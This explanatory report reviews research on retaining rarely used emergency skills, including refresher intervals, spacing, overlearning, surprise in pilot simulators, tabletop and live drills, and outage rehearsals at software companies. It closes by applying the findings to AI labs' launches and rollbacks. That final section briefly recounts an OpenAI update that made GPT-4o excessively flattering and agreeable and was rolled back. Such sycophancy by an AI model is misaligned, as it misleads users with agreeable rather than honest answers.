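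interval = 6.5 months × (¼ ÷ ½) = 3.25 months

A trainee who improved from 20 points to 80 would be down to 65 by then. If an emergency is equally likely on any day, it will come on average about seven weeks after the last session. At that point the trainee would have lost an eighth of the gain and would score 72 or 73.

The limit of one quarter is only an example, and a real limit should be based on the standard the task requires. If the pass mark were 75, this trainee could lose only a twelfth of the gain and would need a refresher about once a month.

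The calculation assumes that each refresher brings people back to their level at the end of training, that they then forget at the same rate as before, and that they get no practice in between. It also applies an average from many physical tasks to one task. Even if the average is right, some people will fall below the limit before the next session.

The most important assumption is that people lose their gain in a straight line over time. The table shows how long they would take to lose a quarter of it under the forgetting curves described earlier. On every curve, they lose half of it in six to seven months.

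| Forgetting curve | Time to lose a quarter of the gain |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the end of training | 3.25 months |
| Exponential | 2.7 months |
| Straight line after an early drop | 1.5 months |
| Power law | 8 days |

If the power law is right, people who take a refresher every 3.25 months would lose about 45% of their gain before each one. A test after one month would show which curve is more accurate, because the straight line from the end of training predicts a loss of 8% of the gain by then and the power law predicts 36%.

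### Spacing the sessions

According to research on the spacing effect, people remember material for longer when they spread their practice out than when they do it all at once. In *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) reviewed 317 experiments and concluded that the best gap between study sessions grows with the time until the test. But most of the experiments tested people within a day of studying, so the results gave little guidance on schedules that last for months.

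Cepeda, Vul and colleagues therefore ran a much longer experiment online with 1,354 people (*Spacing Effects in Learning*, 2008). Participants learned 32 obscure facts, such as who invented snow golf, until they had answered each question correctly once. They studied the facts again after a gap of three minutes to 105 days, and took a final test 7 to 350 days after that. Everyone had the same amount of practice in the second session. The table shows the estimated best gap for each delay before the final test, and how much more people recalled with the best gap tested than with almost no gap.

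| Time from second session to test | Best gap between sessions | Gap as a share of that time | Improvement in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

To choose the best gap, people need to know how long they must remember the material. A nurse can't plan around the next cardiac arrest the way a student plans around an exam, because its date is unknown.

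The formula that Cepeda and colleagues fitted to their results suggests that this is less of a problem than it seems:

recall = A × (1 + 0.011t)^(−R)

A = 0.76 + 0.24 × e^(−0.017g)

R = 1 + 0.092 × (ln(g + 1) − 3.453)²

Here g is the gap between the two sessions and t is the time since the second one, both in days. A is the share of facts people recall at the end of the second session. It is lower after a long gap because they have forgotten more in the meantime. R is the rate of forgetting afterwards, which is lowest for a gap of about 31 days. The next table gives the recall the formula predicts.

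| Gap between sessions | After 7 days | After 35 days | After 70 days | After 350 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 89% | 66% | 50% | 15% |
| 21 days | 86% | 67% | 52% | 19% |
| 105 days | 74% | 55% | 42% | 13% |

A three-week gap comes within about three percentage points of the best possible result at all four delays. Someone who can hold only one refresher and doesn't know when people will need the material could reasonably hold it after three or four weeks.

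These results come from facts rather than procedures, and from a single refresher. With regular refreshers, the time since the last session is at most the interval between sessions, so more frequent sessions leave people less time to forget, even if each one does less to slow forgetting. For emergency staff, the spacing effect is mainly a reason not to put the year's practice into one week.

The CPR trial that compared daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly practice had a second phase, which tested spacing on a physical skill. In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022) retested the students after a further three or six months. Those who had trained daily or weekly began this phase with better chest compressions but got significantly worse, while those who had trained monthly or quarterly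 held their level. By the retest, the two groups no longer differed significantly, and they didn't differ significantly after a year of refreshers either.

Spacing therefore slowed forgetting, but only enough to cancel the initial advantage of the students who had trained quickly. Oermann and colleagues suggest that hospitals hold the first sessions days apart and later ones months apart. This seems sensible for new staff, who could face an emergency in their first month, because the daily group finished its four sessions in four days while the quarterly group needed nine months. However, the trial did not compare widening intervals with fixed ones.

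### Practising beyond the first correct attempt

If an organisation can't run refreshers often, it could instead have people keep practising during initial training after they can already do the task correctly, which is called overlearning. Schendel and Hagman (1980), in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals*, tested this with 38 US Army reservists who learned to take apart and reassemble a machine gun, a task with 35 scored steps.

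Soldiers in one group stopped after their first attempt without a mistake. A second group overlearned by immediately doing as many attempts again, so a soldier who had needed two did two more. A third group did the extra attempts four weeks later, as a refresher. After eight weeks, the soldiers who had stopped made 6.2 errors on average, those who had overlearned made 2.2, and those who had the refresher made 2.7. The difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

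Overlearning added 15 to 20 minutes to about half an hour of training, and nobody had to return for another session. Schendel and Hagman suggest that the Army could hold half as many refreshers with twice as much practice in each. But the refresher in their experiment was rather weak. It began without a demonstration, and only five of the 12 soldiers were working without errors by the end.

The soldiers also forgot faster at first. Those in the refresher group made 5.3 errors when they returned after four weeks, nearly as many as the first group made after eight. That fits a curve with an early drop in skill much better than a straight line.

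The benefit of overlearning seems to shrink quickly, even over eight weeks, which is a short time in emergency work. In *The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (2005), Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues had 130 students learn which countries ten cities were in, with either five or 20 rounds of practice. After one week, students with 20 rounds recalled 70% and those with five recalled 31%. Eight weeks after that, the figures were 24% and 17%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

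This helps explain why overlearning has a good reputation. Rohrer and colleagues describe a 1992 meta-analysis of 11 studies of mental tasks, which found an average benefit of 0.75 standard deviations. Most of those studies tested people within a week, and all tested them within four weeks.

Physical skills may follow a similar course over a longer period. Gawron describes an experiment in which 465 students spent either one hour or eight hours practising how to keep a moving target aligned. After two years without practice, the two groups performed equally well. The benefit of extra repetitions also disappeared within months in the Army's artillery study. Overlearning is therefore most useful when people will probably need a skill soon, or when they need to retain it until their first refresher.

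### Predicting when each person needs a refresher

A fixed refresher interval gives some people too much practice and others too little, and people are poor judges of how much they need. Before the final test, Schendel and Hagman asked the soldiers how many attempts they would need to do the machine gun task correctly again. Their estimates barely correlated with the actual number (0.08). Most estimates were within one attempt, but soldiers needed only about two attempts on average, so it was easy to guess that closely.

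Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have developed a formula, the Predictive Performance Equation, that estimates a person's future performance from past sessions. According to Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark (2019), it combines three findings: performance improves with practice, declines with time, and lasts longer when people space their practice. Walsh, Gluck and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Theoretic Adequacy and Applied Potential of Computational Models*, explain that it draws on earlier models of learning and memory. The main part is:

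strength = N^c × T^(−d)

N is the number of practice attempts so far. T is the average time since those attempts, with recent ones counting for more. The value of c determines how fast the person learns, and d determines how fast they forget. If c is 0.1 and d is 0.2, for example, doubling the number of attempts raises strength by 7%, and doubling the time since practice lowers it by 13%.

The forgetting rate d depends on how far apart the attempts were:

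d = b + m × average of [1 ÷ ln(gap + e)]

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and b and m are numbers that the software adjusts to fit the person's record. If the gaps are in days, two attempts in a row add a value of 1 to the average, while two attempts 30 days apart add 0.29. Wider spacing therefore gives a lower d and slower forgetting. A last step turns strength into a predicted score between 0 and 1:

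score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((τ − strength) ÷ s))

The predicted score is one half when strength equals τ, and s determines how sharply the score changes around that point. The scheduling software needs only the dates and scores of earlier sessions. It fits the equation to them, finds the day the predicted score will drop to the pass mark, and schedules the next session for that day.

Oermann and colleagues tested the scheduler in the second phase of the CPR trial. They randomly assigned students to a year of refreshers every three months, every six months, or on dates set by the software. The target was a compression score of 75 out of 100. Students in the software group who had not yet reached a stable score above 75 returned after a week, and nobody waited more than six months.

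Students on personal schedules averaged 3.3 sessions, compared with four on the three-month schedule and two on the six-month one. About half of the students on personal schedules needed only two, but 4% had ten, the most the researchers allowed. After a year, students on the personal and three-month schedules did equally well at compressions, and both groups beat the six-month group by about a third of a standard deviation. Scores also varied less among students on personal schedules, so fewer did badly.

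A hospital with 100 nurses would need about 70 fewer sessions a year than under the three-month schedule. The reduction might be larger without the six-month limit, because the software often predicted that students could wait longer. But the hospital would have to arrange a different date for each nurse, which Oermann and colleagues found burdensome.

Some of the benefit could come from recent practice. The software called weaker students back sooner, so some of them may have practised shortly before the final test, which would raise the lowest scores. Only 225 of the original 475 students completed the year, mostly because others had graduated and moved away. The manikin manufacturer funded the study, and three of the study's five authors had helped to invent the scheduler.

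The method also needs a reliable score from several sessions, which a manikin can provide in minutes. In the trial, the method used only compression scores, so it could not respond when a student's ventilations got worse. Few organisations have comparable scores for how well their staff diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

### Practice, tests and mental rehearsal

Refreshers also differ in what people do in them. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three kinds of refresher in a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. In each of three experiments, about 80 engineering students spent two hours learning to start up the plant. The procedure had a fixed order in one experiment, depended on temperature readings in another, and involved doing two sequences at once in the third.

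A week later, some students practised the start-up four times with the manual at hand. Others took a skill test, with one attempt and no help. A third group did mental rehearsal on a computer, putting the steps in order, filling in missing words and looking for errors, without operating the plant. The rest had no refresher. The table shows the share of possible mistakes that students made on their first attempt two weeks after the initial training.

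| Refresher | Fixed order | Order depends on readings | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Mental rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

At the end of training, the groups had made between 11% and 27% of the possible mistakes. Across the three experiments, full practice clearly limited mistakes best, and the skill test and mental rehearsal were about equal. The test did not beat practice here, although research on memory for written material often finds that a test helps people more than further study. Repetition may explain the advantage of practice, because students in the practice group operated the plant four times and those in the test group only once.

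When the order of steps depended on readings, students who had rehearsed mentally made the same share of mistakes as those who had taken the skill test. But they produced less than one litre of purified gas, while the tested students produced an average of 160 litres, so knowing the steps was evidently not enough to run the plant on time.

Frank and Kluge think a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although all three refreshers took about half an hour in their experiments. A refresher could also combine a test with practice, as the CPR sessions in the nursing trial did. The plant experiments used beginners and lasted only weeks, so they can't show which refresher works best for experienced operators after a year.

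Two smaller studies suggest that short refreshers can help in real occupations. In *What should I do now?*, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios after refreshing their skills in a virtual-reality simulation. *Retention of En Route Cricothyroidotomy Skills* followed beginners who had learned to cut an opening in the front of a patient's neck to let air in. To pass, they had to finish within 40 seconds and score at least nine out of ten on a checklist. Only 32% passed after six months and 14% after 12. They then had a brief refresher, and several months later, at the 24-month mark, 60% of those tested passed.

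When people can foresee a period of risk, they can rehearse just before it. Operators who know when they will restart a plant, for example, could practise in a simulator that morning. The solo warm-up that helped the oil-rig teams in Arthur and colleagues' study worked in much the same way. Such a rehearsal can replace some regular refreshers for planned but infrequent work, but not for emergencies that come without warning.

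### When a checklist can replace memory

For a long procedure with arbitrary steps, a good checklist may be worth more than any refresher schedule. The Army's forecasts for boresighting give an idea of how large the benefit might be. A checklist also helps when procedures change, because an organisation can correct one document faster than it can retrain everyone, provided people use the current version.

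People have to identify a problem before they can choose the right checklist. In the airline experiment, 94% of pilots noticed that something was wrong when their heading indicator failed, but only 56% worked out what it was. The others could not have known which checklist to open. An alarm that identifies the fault would help them, as long as its designers anticipated that fault. Otherwise, staff need to practise diagnosis, and rehearsing the steps that follow won't give them that practice.

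Checklists also take time to read. Someone opening a patient's airway has 40 seconds to meet the standard, and reading ten short instructions at three seconds each would take 30 of them. Airlines have pilots memorise the first actions for some emergencies and read the remaining steps once the aircraft is under control. The same division would work elsewhere, with staff continuing to practise the few actions that can't wait and using a checklist for everything else.

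The Army's artillery study showed that even with enough time, people may not find the right page or have a free hand to hold it. Finding and following the checklist is therefore a skill, and a refresher should include it. The instructor shouldn't hand out the correct page at the start, because then nobody practises looking for it.

Automatic safeguards can remove more of the burden. An automated defibrillator analyses the patient's heart rhythm and gives spoken instructions, so the rescuer doesn't have to interpret the rhythm or remember when to give a shock. Someone still has to recognise the cardiac arrest, fetch the device, attach the pads and keep up compressions. A safeguard that acts entirely on its own, such as a valve that opens when pressure gets too high, can work before anyone notices the problem.

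But a safeguard only covers the events its designers planned for, and it can fail. The more reliable it is, the less often people do the job themselves, so their skills may be at their weakest when it stops working. The airline pilots had this difficulty when navigating without the flight management computer. An organisation that relies on a safeguard can either keep practising the manual response or install an independent backup. If it does neither, it should not count on staff to take over.

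## Whether drills prepare people for an unexpected event

People can carry out a procedure correctly in a drill and still fail in a real emergency, even if they have forgotten nothing. In simulator experiments, airline pilots responded correctly to emergencies they expected, but often made mistakes when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Practice with varied, unannounced faults helped pilots cope with a new version of a problem they had trained for, but researchers tested them in the same session, not after a delay. Tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through its response to an invented emergency, are inexpensive and popular, but few studies have checked whether these exercises change what people do later.

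### What an emergency adds to a drill

In many drills, trainees know which emergency is coming and only have to respond to it. In a real emergency, they must first notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and decide to act. Then they have to carry out the procedure while startled or confused.

Pilots who know how to recover from a stall, in which the wings lose the lift needed for normal flight, must recognise the stall before they can use that knowledge. TU Delft's *Unpredictable training better prepares pilots for emergencies* describes how the autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected at night in 2009 while the instruments gave conflicting information. The flight control system also stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. For several minutes the pilots had no idea what the problem was, and they were still trying to work it out when the aircraft crashed into the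 Atlantic.

Psychologists distinguish surprise from startle. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) describes surprise as a mismatch between new information and what a person expected, and startle as a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A pilot can be surprised but not startled by a slowly failing instrument, or startled by a loud bang they expected.

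Startle and surprise also cause different problems. Startle quickly raises stress, which can impair thinking and control of movement. Surprised people have to revise their understanding of the situation, which psychologists call a frame, before they can choose the right response. Until they do, they may not recall a procedure they know well, because they don't think they are in the situation it is meant for.

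### The same emergencies, expected and unexpected

Casner, Geven and Williams tested the difference in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), using 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots faced a stall, an engine failure and wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction), each once as airlines usually present it in training and once unexpectedly, in different circumstances.

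According to the publisher's summary, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 pilots responded correctly to every event that followed the training routine. When the same events came unexpectedly, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, and they took longer to respond. An airline that tested only the routine versions would have passed every pilot. Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert add in *How Can Procedures and Checklists Help Pilots in Abnormal Flight Situations?* that the pilots' actions, decisions and flying varied more than their performance in routine training might suggest.

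The researchers blamed predictable training. Casner said that in most drills, people know "exactly what's coming and when". Geven argued that recognising an emergency in its many forms is a separate skill that pilots have to learn and that ordinary drills don't teach. This could help explain the earlier finding that experienced pilots noticed faulty instruments but often failed to diagnose them.

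The experiment shows that success in a routine drill is weak evidence of success in an unexpected event, but it doesn't show why. The unexpected versions were both surprising and unfamiliar, and either the surprise or the unfamiliarity could have caused the errors. Landman, Groen and colleagues also note that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. All the pilots had conventional airline training, so the experiment couldn't test whether a different kind of training would have helped.

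Landman, Groen and colleagues gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once announced and once as a surprise, to separate the effect of surprise from that of unfamiliarity. Half the pilots had the surprise first. All had practised recovering from stalls in the simulator minutes before.

To surprise the pilots, the researchers told them that the stall exercises were over and that the next part of the session would be about illusions of movement. They then asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle. As the pilots looked away from their instruments, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and stalled the aircraft.

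The researchers scored four parts of the recovery, such as whether the pilot lowered the nose before doing anything else. Fourteen pilots got fewer of them right when surprised, six got the same number and none got more. The average drop was 1.35 parts. Forgetting can't explain the drop, because the pilots had just practised and the order of the two stalls varied.

The surprise made the pilots follow the procedure less well, but they all recovered without a dangerous loss of height. Some had also made mistakes in the announced stall, and the researchers could not rule out that more thorough training might protect pilots against surprise. Looking away from the instruments may also explain part of the effect, although several pilots said the distraction was realistic.

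### Practising with varied and unannounced faults

If people do worse when surprised, one remedy is to make practice less predictable. Inside Science, a news service, describes an experiment in which Dutch researchers told one group of pilots about the control problems they would face and left another group to work them out.

In the experiment, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, which was unfamiliar to most of them. Both groups practised 14 short flights with engine or rudder failures, for about half an hour in total. The predictable group knew what would fail, and repeated each exercise several times before moving on. The varied group knew only that something would go wrong, and learned the cause after the first flight in each pair. The researchers also mixed up this group's exercises and changed the wind, the timing and the side on which the engine failed.

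The pilots then flew from a different airport. One engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and the rudder later became much less effective. To land safely, the pilots had to apply what they had practised in a new way. Uneven thrust from the engines could roll the aircraft over at low speed, but they could prevent this by keeping up their speed or using less power from the good engine.

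Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

But the varied practice did not seem to make pilots better at handling surprises in general. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator gradually began to show too low a speed, a fault neither group had practised, and the varied group was not significantly faster at identifying it. Their much better results with the engine and rudder suggest that they had learned how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, rather than a general skill of staying calm or diagnosing faults. An organisation would therefore need to vary its drills within each kind of emergency it expects, since practice with one kind may not help with another.

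The researchers tested the pilots soon after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would last until an emergency months later. Also, neither group had trained until they were proficient, and varied practice may add less for people who already know a procedure well.

Another change to stall training had smaller effects. Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises*, had 20 pilots slow the aircraft until it approached or entered a stall, so that they experienced the warnings building up. Another 20 started each exercise with the warnings already present and had to recover at once. In a surprise stall afterwards, the two groups reacted about equally fast. The pilots who had experienced the build-up lowered the nose less forcefully but felt under more time pressure. They were also slightly better at telling real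 stalls from false ones, but that difference was just short of statistically significant. Both groups always knew which exercise was next, so the experiment provides little evidence about unpredictability.

No training programme can include every emergency. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US aviation regulator, argues that modern aircraft can get into too many different states for anyone to write a checklist for each. Pilots will sometimes have to improvise. The Dutch experiment suggests that understanding why a procedure works can help them do so, at least when the new problem resembles one they have practised.

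### Tabletop exercises and live drills

In a live drill, people carry out the emergency response on real or simulated equipment instead of talking it through, as they would in a tabletop exercise. The two test different parts of the response, and an unannounced live drill tests more than an announced one.

| What people must do | Tabletop exercise | Announced live drill | Unannounced live drill |
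|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Work out which emergency it is | Only if the leader withholds the answer | Only if the organisers withhold it | Yes |
| Decide what to do and who is in charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out the steps correctly and on time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Act while surprised | No | Rarely | Usually |

A tabletop exercise can reveal that two departments each expect the other to make a decision, or that a plan depends on someone who is on leave. It can't show how long the team would take to assemble or whether the equipment works. *Multi-stakeholder disaster healthcare training as a figurine-based tabletop simulation in coastal Karnataka* notes that full-scale exercises are much more realistic but require extensive planning, trained staff and a lot of money. Many hospitals could therefore hold several tabletop exercises for the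 cost of one full-scale drill.

Much of the evidence for tabletop exercises consists of participants' opinions and tests of what they learned. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of exercises in responding to mass casualties before they reach hospital. Ten studies recorded participants' reactions, ten measured learning and eight scored performance during the exercise. Only two looked at later behaviour, three looked at wider results, and one was a randomised trial.

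Participants' favourable opinions of a drill can be misleading. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, doctors in training rated their confidence at 2 out of 5 before the exercise and 4 afterwards, but their scores on a test of medical knowledge rose only from 63% to 64%. All 13 doctors who answered the final survey still considered the exercise an effective way to learn. That is a small sample, and the exercise may have taught them things that the test didn't cover, such as how to coordinate with others. But their confidence is poor evidence that they had become more capable.

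Researchers still rely on participants' own ratings to evaluate drills. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a four-and-a-half-hour competition for 90 nurses and evaluated it partly with a questionnaire on satisfaction and self-confidence (*Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise program*). The answers can help organisers improve the event, but they can't show how the nurses would perform in a disaster.

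Live drills give more informative measurements. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* followed four Swiss hospital pharmacies through two exercises at least four months apart, using a road accident and a terrorist attack as scenarios. The pharmacies completed 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second, and the time they took to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five.

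Much of that improvement may have come from better planning, since three of the pharmacies wrote a disaster plan after the first exercise and the fourth improved its existing plan. A tabletop exercise might have exposed the missing plans more cheaply, but it could not have measured the 23-minute delay. The study had no comparison group, and the second exercise may have been easier, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the first drill.

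### Unannounced patients

To test whether staff recognize a possible infectious disease, some American health departments send actors to hospitals and clinics without telling those on duty. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 such visits between January and June 2026, in which actors pretended to have symptoms of bird flu. A drill counted as a success if staff gave the actor a mask and moved them to an isolation room, however long that took.

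Staff did both in 60% of the drills. They usually asked the routine questions, about symptoms in 93% of the visits and about recent travel in 80%. But at the first screening, they asked about contact with sick or dead animals in only 10%. Although the actors had instructions to tell the clinician about a sick duck they had handled, even if nobody asked, staff recognised a risk of bird flu in only 63% of the drills. Only a quarter of the clinicians wore all the recommended protective equipment.

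*Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) reports that staff in New York City emergency departments masked and isolated the actor in 78% of 95 earlier drills. The figure for emergency departments in 2026 was 55%. The later drills covered a wider area and a different disease, so the lower figure doesn't show that staff lost skills over the decade. The earlier actors had symptoms of measles or Middle East respiratory syndrome and had recently travelled, which standard screening questions are good at picking up. The bird flu patient in the later drills had not travelled, so staff had to recognise a less familiar pattern.

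A drill's results also depend on how it defines success. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports that New York community health centres successfully screened an actor posing as a patient in 49 of 50 drills. But staff passed if they either provided a mask or referred the patient to the medical team as a possible infection risk, which is an easier standard than both masking and isolating the patient.

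Even these drills may overstate readiness. In 2026, the hospitals and clinics volunteered, their coordinators received a one-page handout on bird flu beforehand, and some staff may have found out about the visit. But the actors could not fake a fever, which may have made the disease harder to recognise.

### How software companies rehearse outages

Software companies can go further than hospitals because they can cause a real failure in their own systems and usually undo it. *The Netflix Simian Army* (2011) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly switches off servers in Netflix's live service. Netflix ran it during working hours, when engineers were available to fix any problems. Engineers knew that any server could disappear, so they had a strong reason to build services that would keep running without it. The method trains people partly by exposing weaknesses, but much of its value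 comes from making an emergency response unnecessary.

*Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), by Kripa Krishnan of Google, describes a company-wide exercise, held every year over several days, in which Google teams break live systems on purpose. The organisers also stop some important experts and leaders from taking part, which shows whether other employees know what to do. This matters because an organisation can lose more experience through departures than through forgetting.

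Google's engineers also rehearse past incidents through role-play. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Beyer, Jones and colleagues, describes a game called Wheel of Misfortune, in which one engineer has to solve a problem, often taken from a real outage. The engineer says what they would check or do, and the leader describes the result. This is a kind of tabletop exercise, but the engineer has to find the cause from clues instead of being told it at the start. It can therefore give people practice in diagnosis with few resources, though it can't show how fast they would work with the real tools.

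The same book describes a live test in which Google's engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred to look for hidden dependencies. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not use important systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to undo the change, but that failed, and they restored access another way within an hour. They had never tested the procedure for undoing the change. A discussion might not have revealed this problem, because everyone might have assumed that undoing the change would be simple. Google afterwards required tests of such procedures before large exercises.

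These accounts give examples of faults that the exercises found, but they barely measure how much better people became at responding. In *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015), Netflix says that rehearsing the loss of an entire region helped it avoid serious disruption when an Amazon database service failed in September 2015. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement of a single event. A stronger test would compare recovery times in teams that had and hadn't rehearsed.

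### Whether drills create false confidence

Critics of drills worry that a team that keeps passing will think it is ready when it isn't. The doctors' tabletop exercise partly supports this concern, since their confidence rose far more than their knowledge. Casner's experiment shows how managers could make the same mistake, because the pilots' perfect results in the familiar exercises didn't predict how they would do in the others. But neither study followed people into a real emergency, so neither can show that overconfidence led anyone to do worse in one.

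Defenders of drills can reply that the fault lies with predictable ones. An unannounced drill tests whether people notice the problem. Varying the scenario makes it harder to succeed by memorising a sequence, and scoring the response gives managers better evidence than participants' impressions. The bird flu drills had all three features, if the change of disease from earlier rounds counts as variation, and few people would take their results as a sign of readiness. None of the studies tested whether such drills bring people's confidence closer to their ability, though they probably help.

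Organisations may resist these drills because people look worse in them. In the Dutch experiment, the varied group was slower to identify some faults during practice but did far better in the surprise test. A manager who judged the two programmes by performance in training would have chosen the less effective one.

Varied drills are also harder to score. Haslbeck, Gontar and Schubert note that standard scenarios give instructors objective criteria, which matters when a pilot's licence depends on the result. In the New York drills, the organisers changed the disease from one round to the next but always measured how long staff took to mask and isolate the patient. An organisation could make its own varied drills easier to score by changing the cause of the emergency but timing the same few actions, such as raising the alarm and stopping the harm. It would still need to allow for some scenarios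 being harder than others.

Live surprise drills carry risks, as Google's accidental outage shows. Organisers can reduce these risks by telling a few supervisors in advance, agreeing who can stop the exercise, and testing beforehand that they can undo whatever they break. If a live drill is still too dangerous, they can surprise people in a simulator without putting the real system at risk.

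## Which emergency skills AI labs rarely use

OpenAI now launches a major model about every eight weeks and Anthropic about every six, while a lab can go more than a year between emergency rollbacks. Staff practice many of the technical steps of a rollback in their ordinary work, but they get less practice diagnosing an unfamiliar problem and deciding to act. AI assistance may be reducing that practice further.

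### How often labs launch models

The two companies have launched major models much more often since August 2025 than in 2023 and early 2024, when major AI launches came about once or twice a year. In that earlier period, OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, with one large upgrade in between. Many people still think launches come at that pace. The table shows the launches since August 2025, leaving out the companies' smaller and cheaper models.

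| OpenAI model | Launch | Days since last | Anthropic model | Launch | Days since last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 12 |
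| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 48 |

The average gap was 58 days at OpenAI and 44 at Anthropic. Launches are more frequent when smaller models are included. Anthropic's *Release notes* and *Claude Platform release notes* together list 13 launch dates between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.2, or about one every 29 days. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and three more sets of models by the end of October. GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

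Staff who work on every launch practise more often than the nurses who practised quarterly in the resuscitation trials. A large lab may divide launches among several teams, so each engineer could go longer between launches.

### What still comes about once a year

New generations of models come out less often. GPT-6 Astra came 392 days after GPT-5, and Fable 5, the first Claude 5 model for general use, came 383 days after the first Claude 4 models.

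Labs also rarely decide for the first time that a model needs stricter safeguards. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it placed Claude Opus 4 on the third level of its four-level safety scale. Eleven months later it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software.

OpenAI has made such decisions about every seven months. It first applied its safeguards for "High" biological capability in July 2025 and for "High" cybersecurity capability in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra then became its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*).

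Each of these decisions was new in some way, so remembering the previous one would have prepared staff only partly. But labs usually make such decisions before a launch, when staff have time to consult documents and each other. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "multiple weeks" of looking for weaknesses before that model's limited preview. Staff responding to a dangerous model already in use may have only hours.

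### Rollbacks

A rollback replaces a deployed AI model with an earlier version. The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI describes its response in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It finished the release on Friday 25 April and monitored the update over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

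Staff therefore spent longer recognising the problem than restoring the old version. Some expert testers had also warned before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update, and OpenAI launched it anyway. Practice at switching between versions would not have helped with the decision to launch.

Six weeks later, on 6 June 2025, OpenAI began another rollback on a smaller scale. It rolled back an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no other model rollback up to August 2026, and Releasebot's copy of them, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists no others up to 24 November 2026. OpenAI may have reversed small changes without announcing them. If it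 didn't, anyone who worked on the o4-mini rollback had by then gone more than 17 months without another real one.

Other cases involved the software and settings around a model, but they required similar skills. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened the time that GPT-5.2 could spend on difficult questions, and it did not restore the setting until 4 February. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explains how three overlapping bugs made Claude's answers worse. The first bug appeared on 5 August 2025, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made them hard to tell apart.

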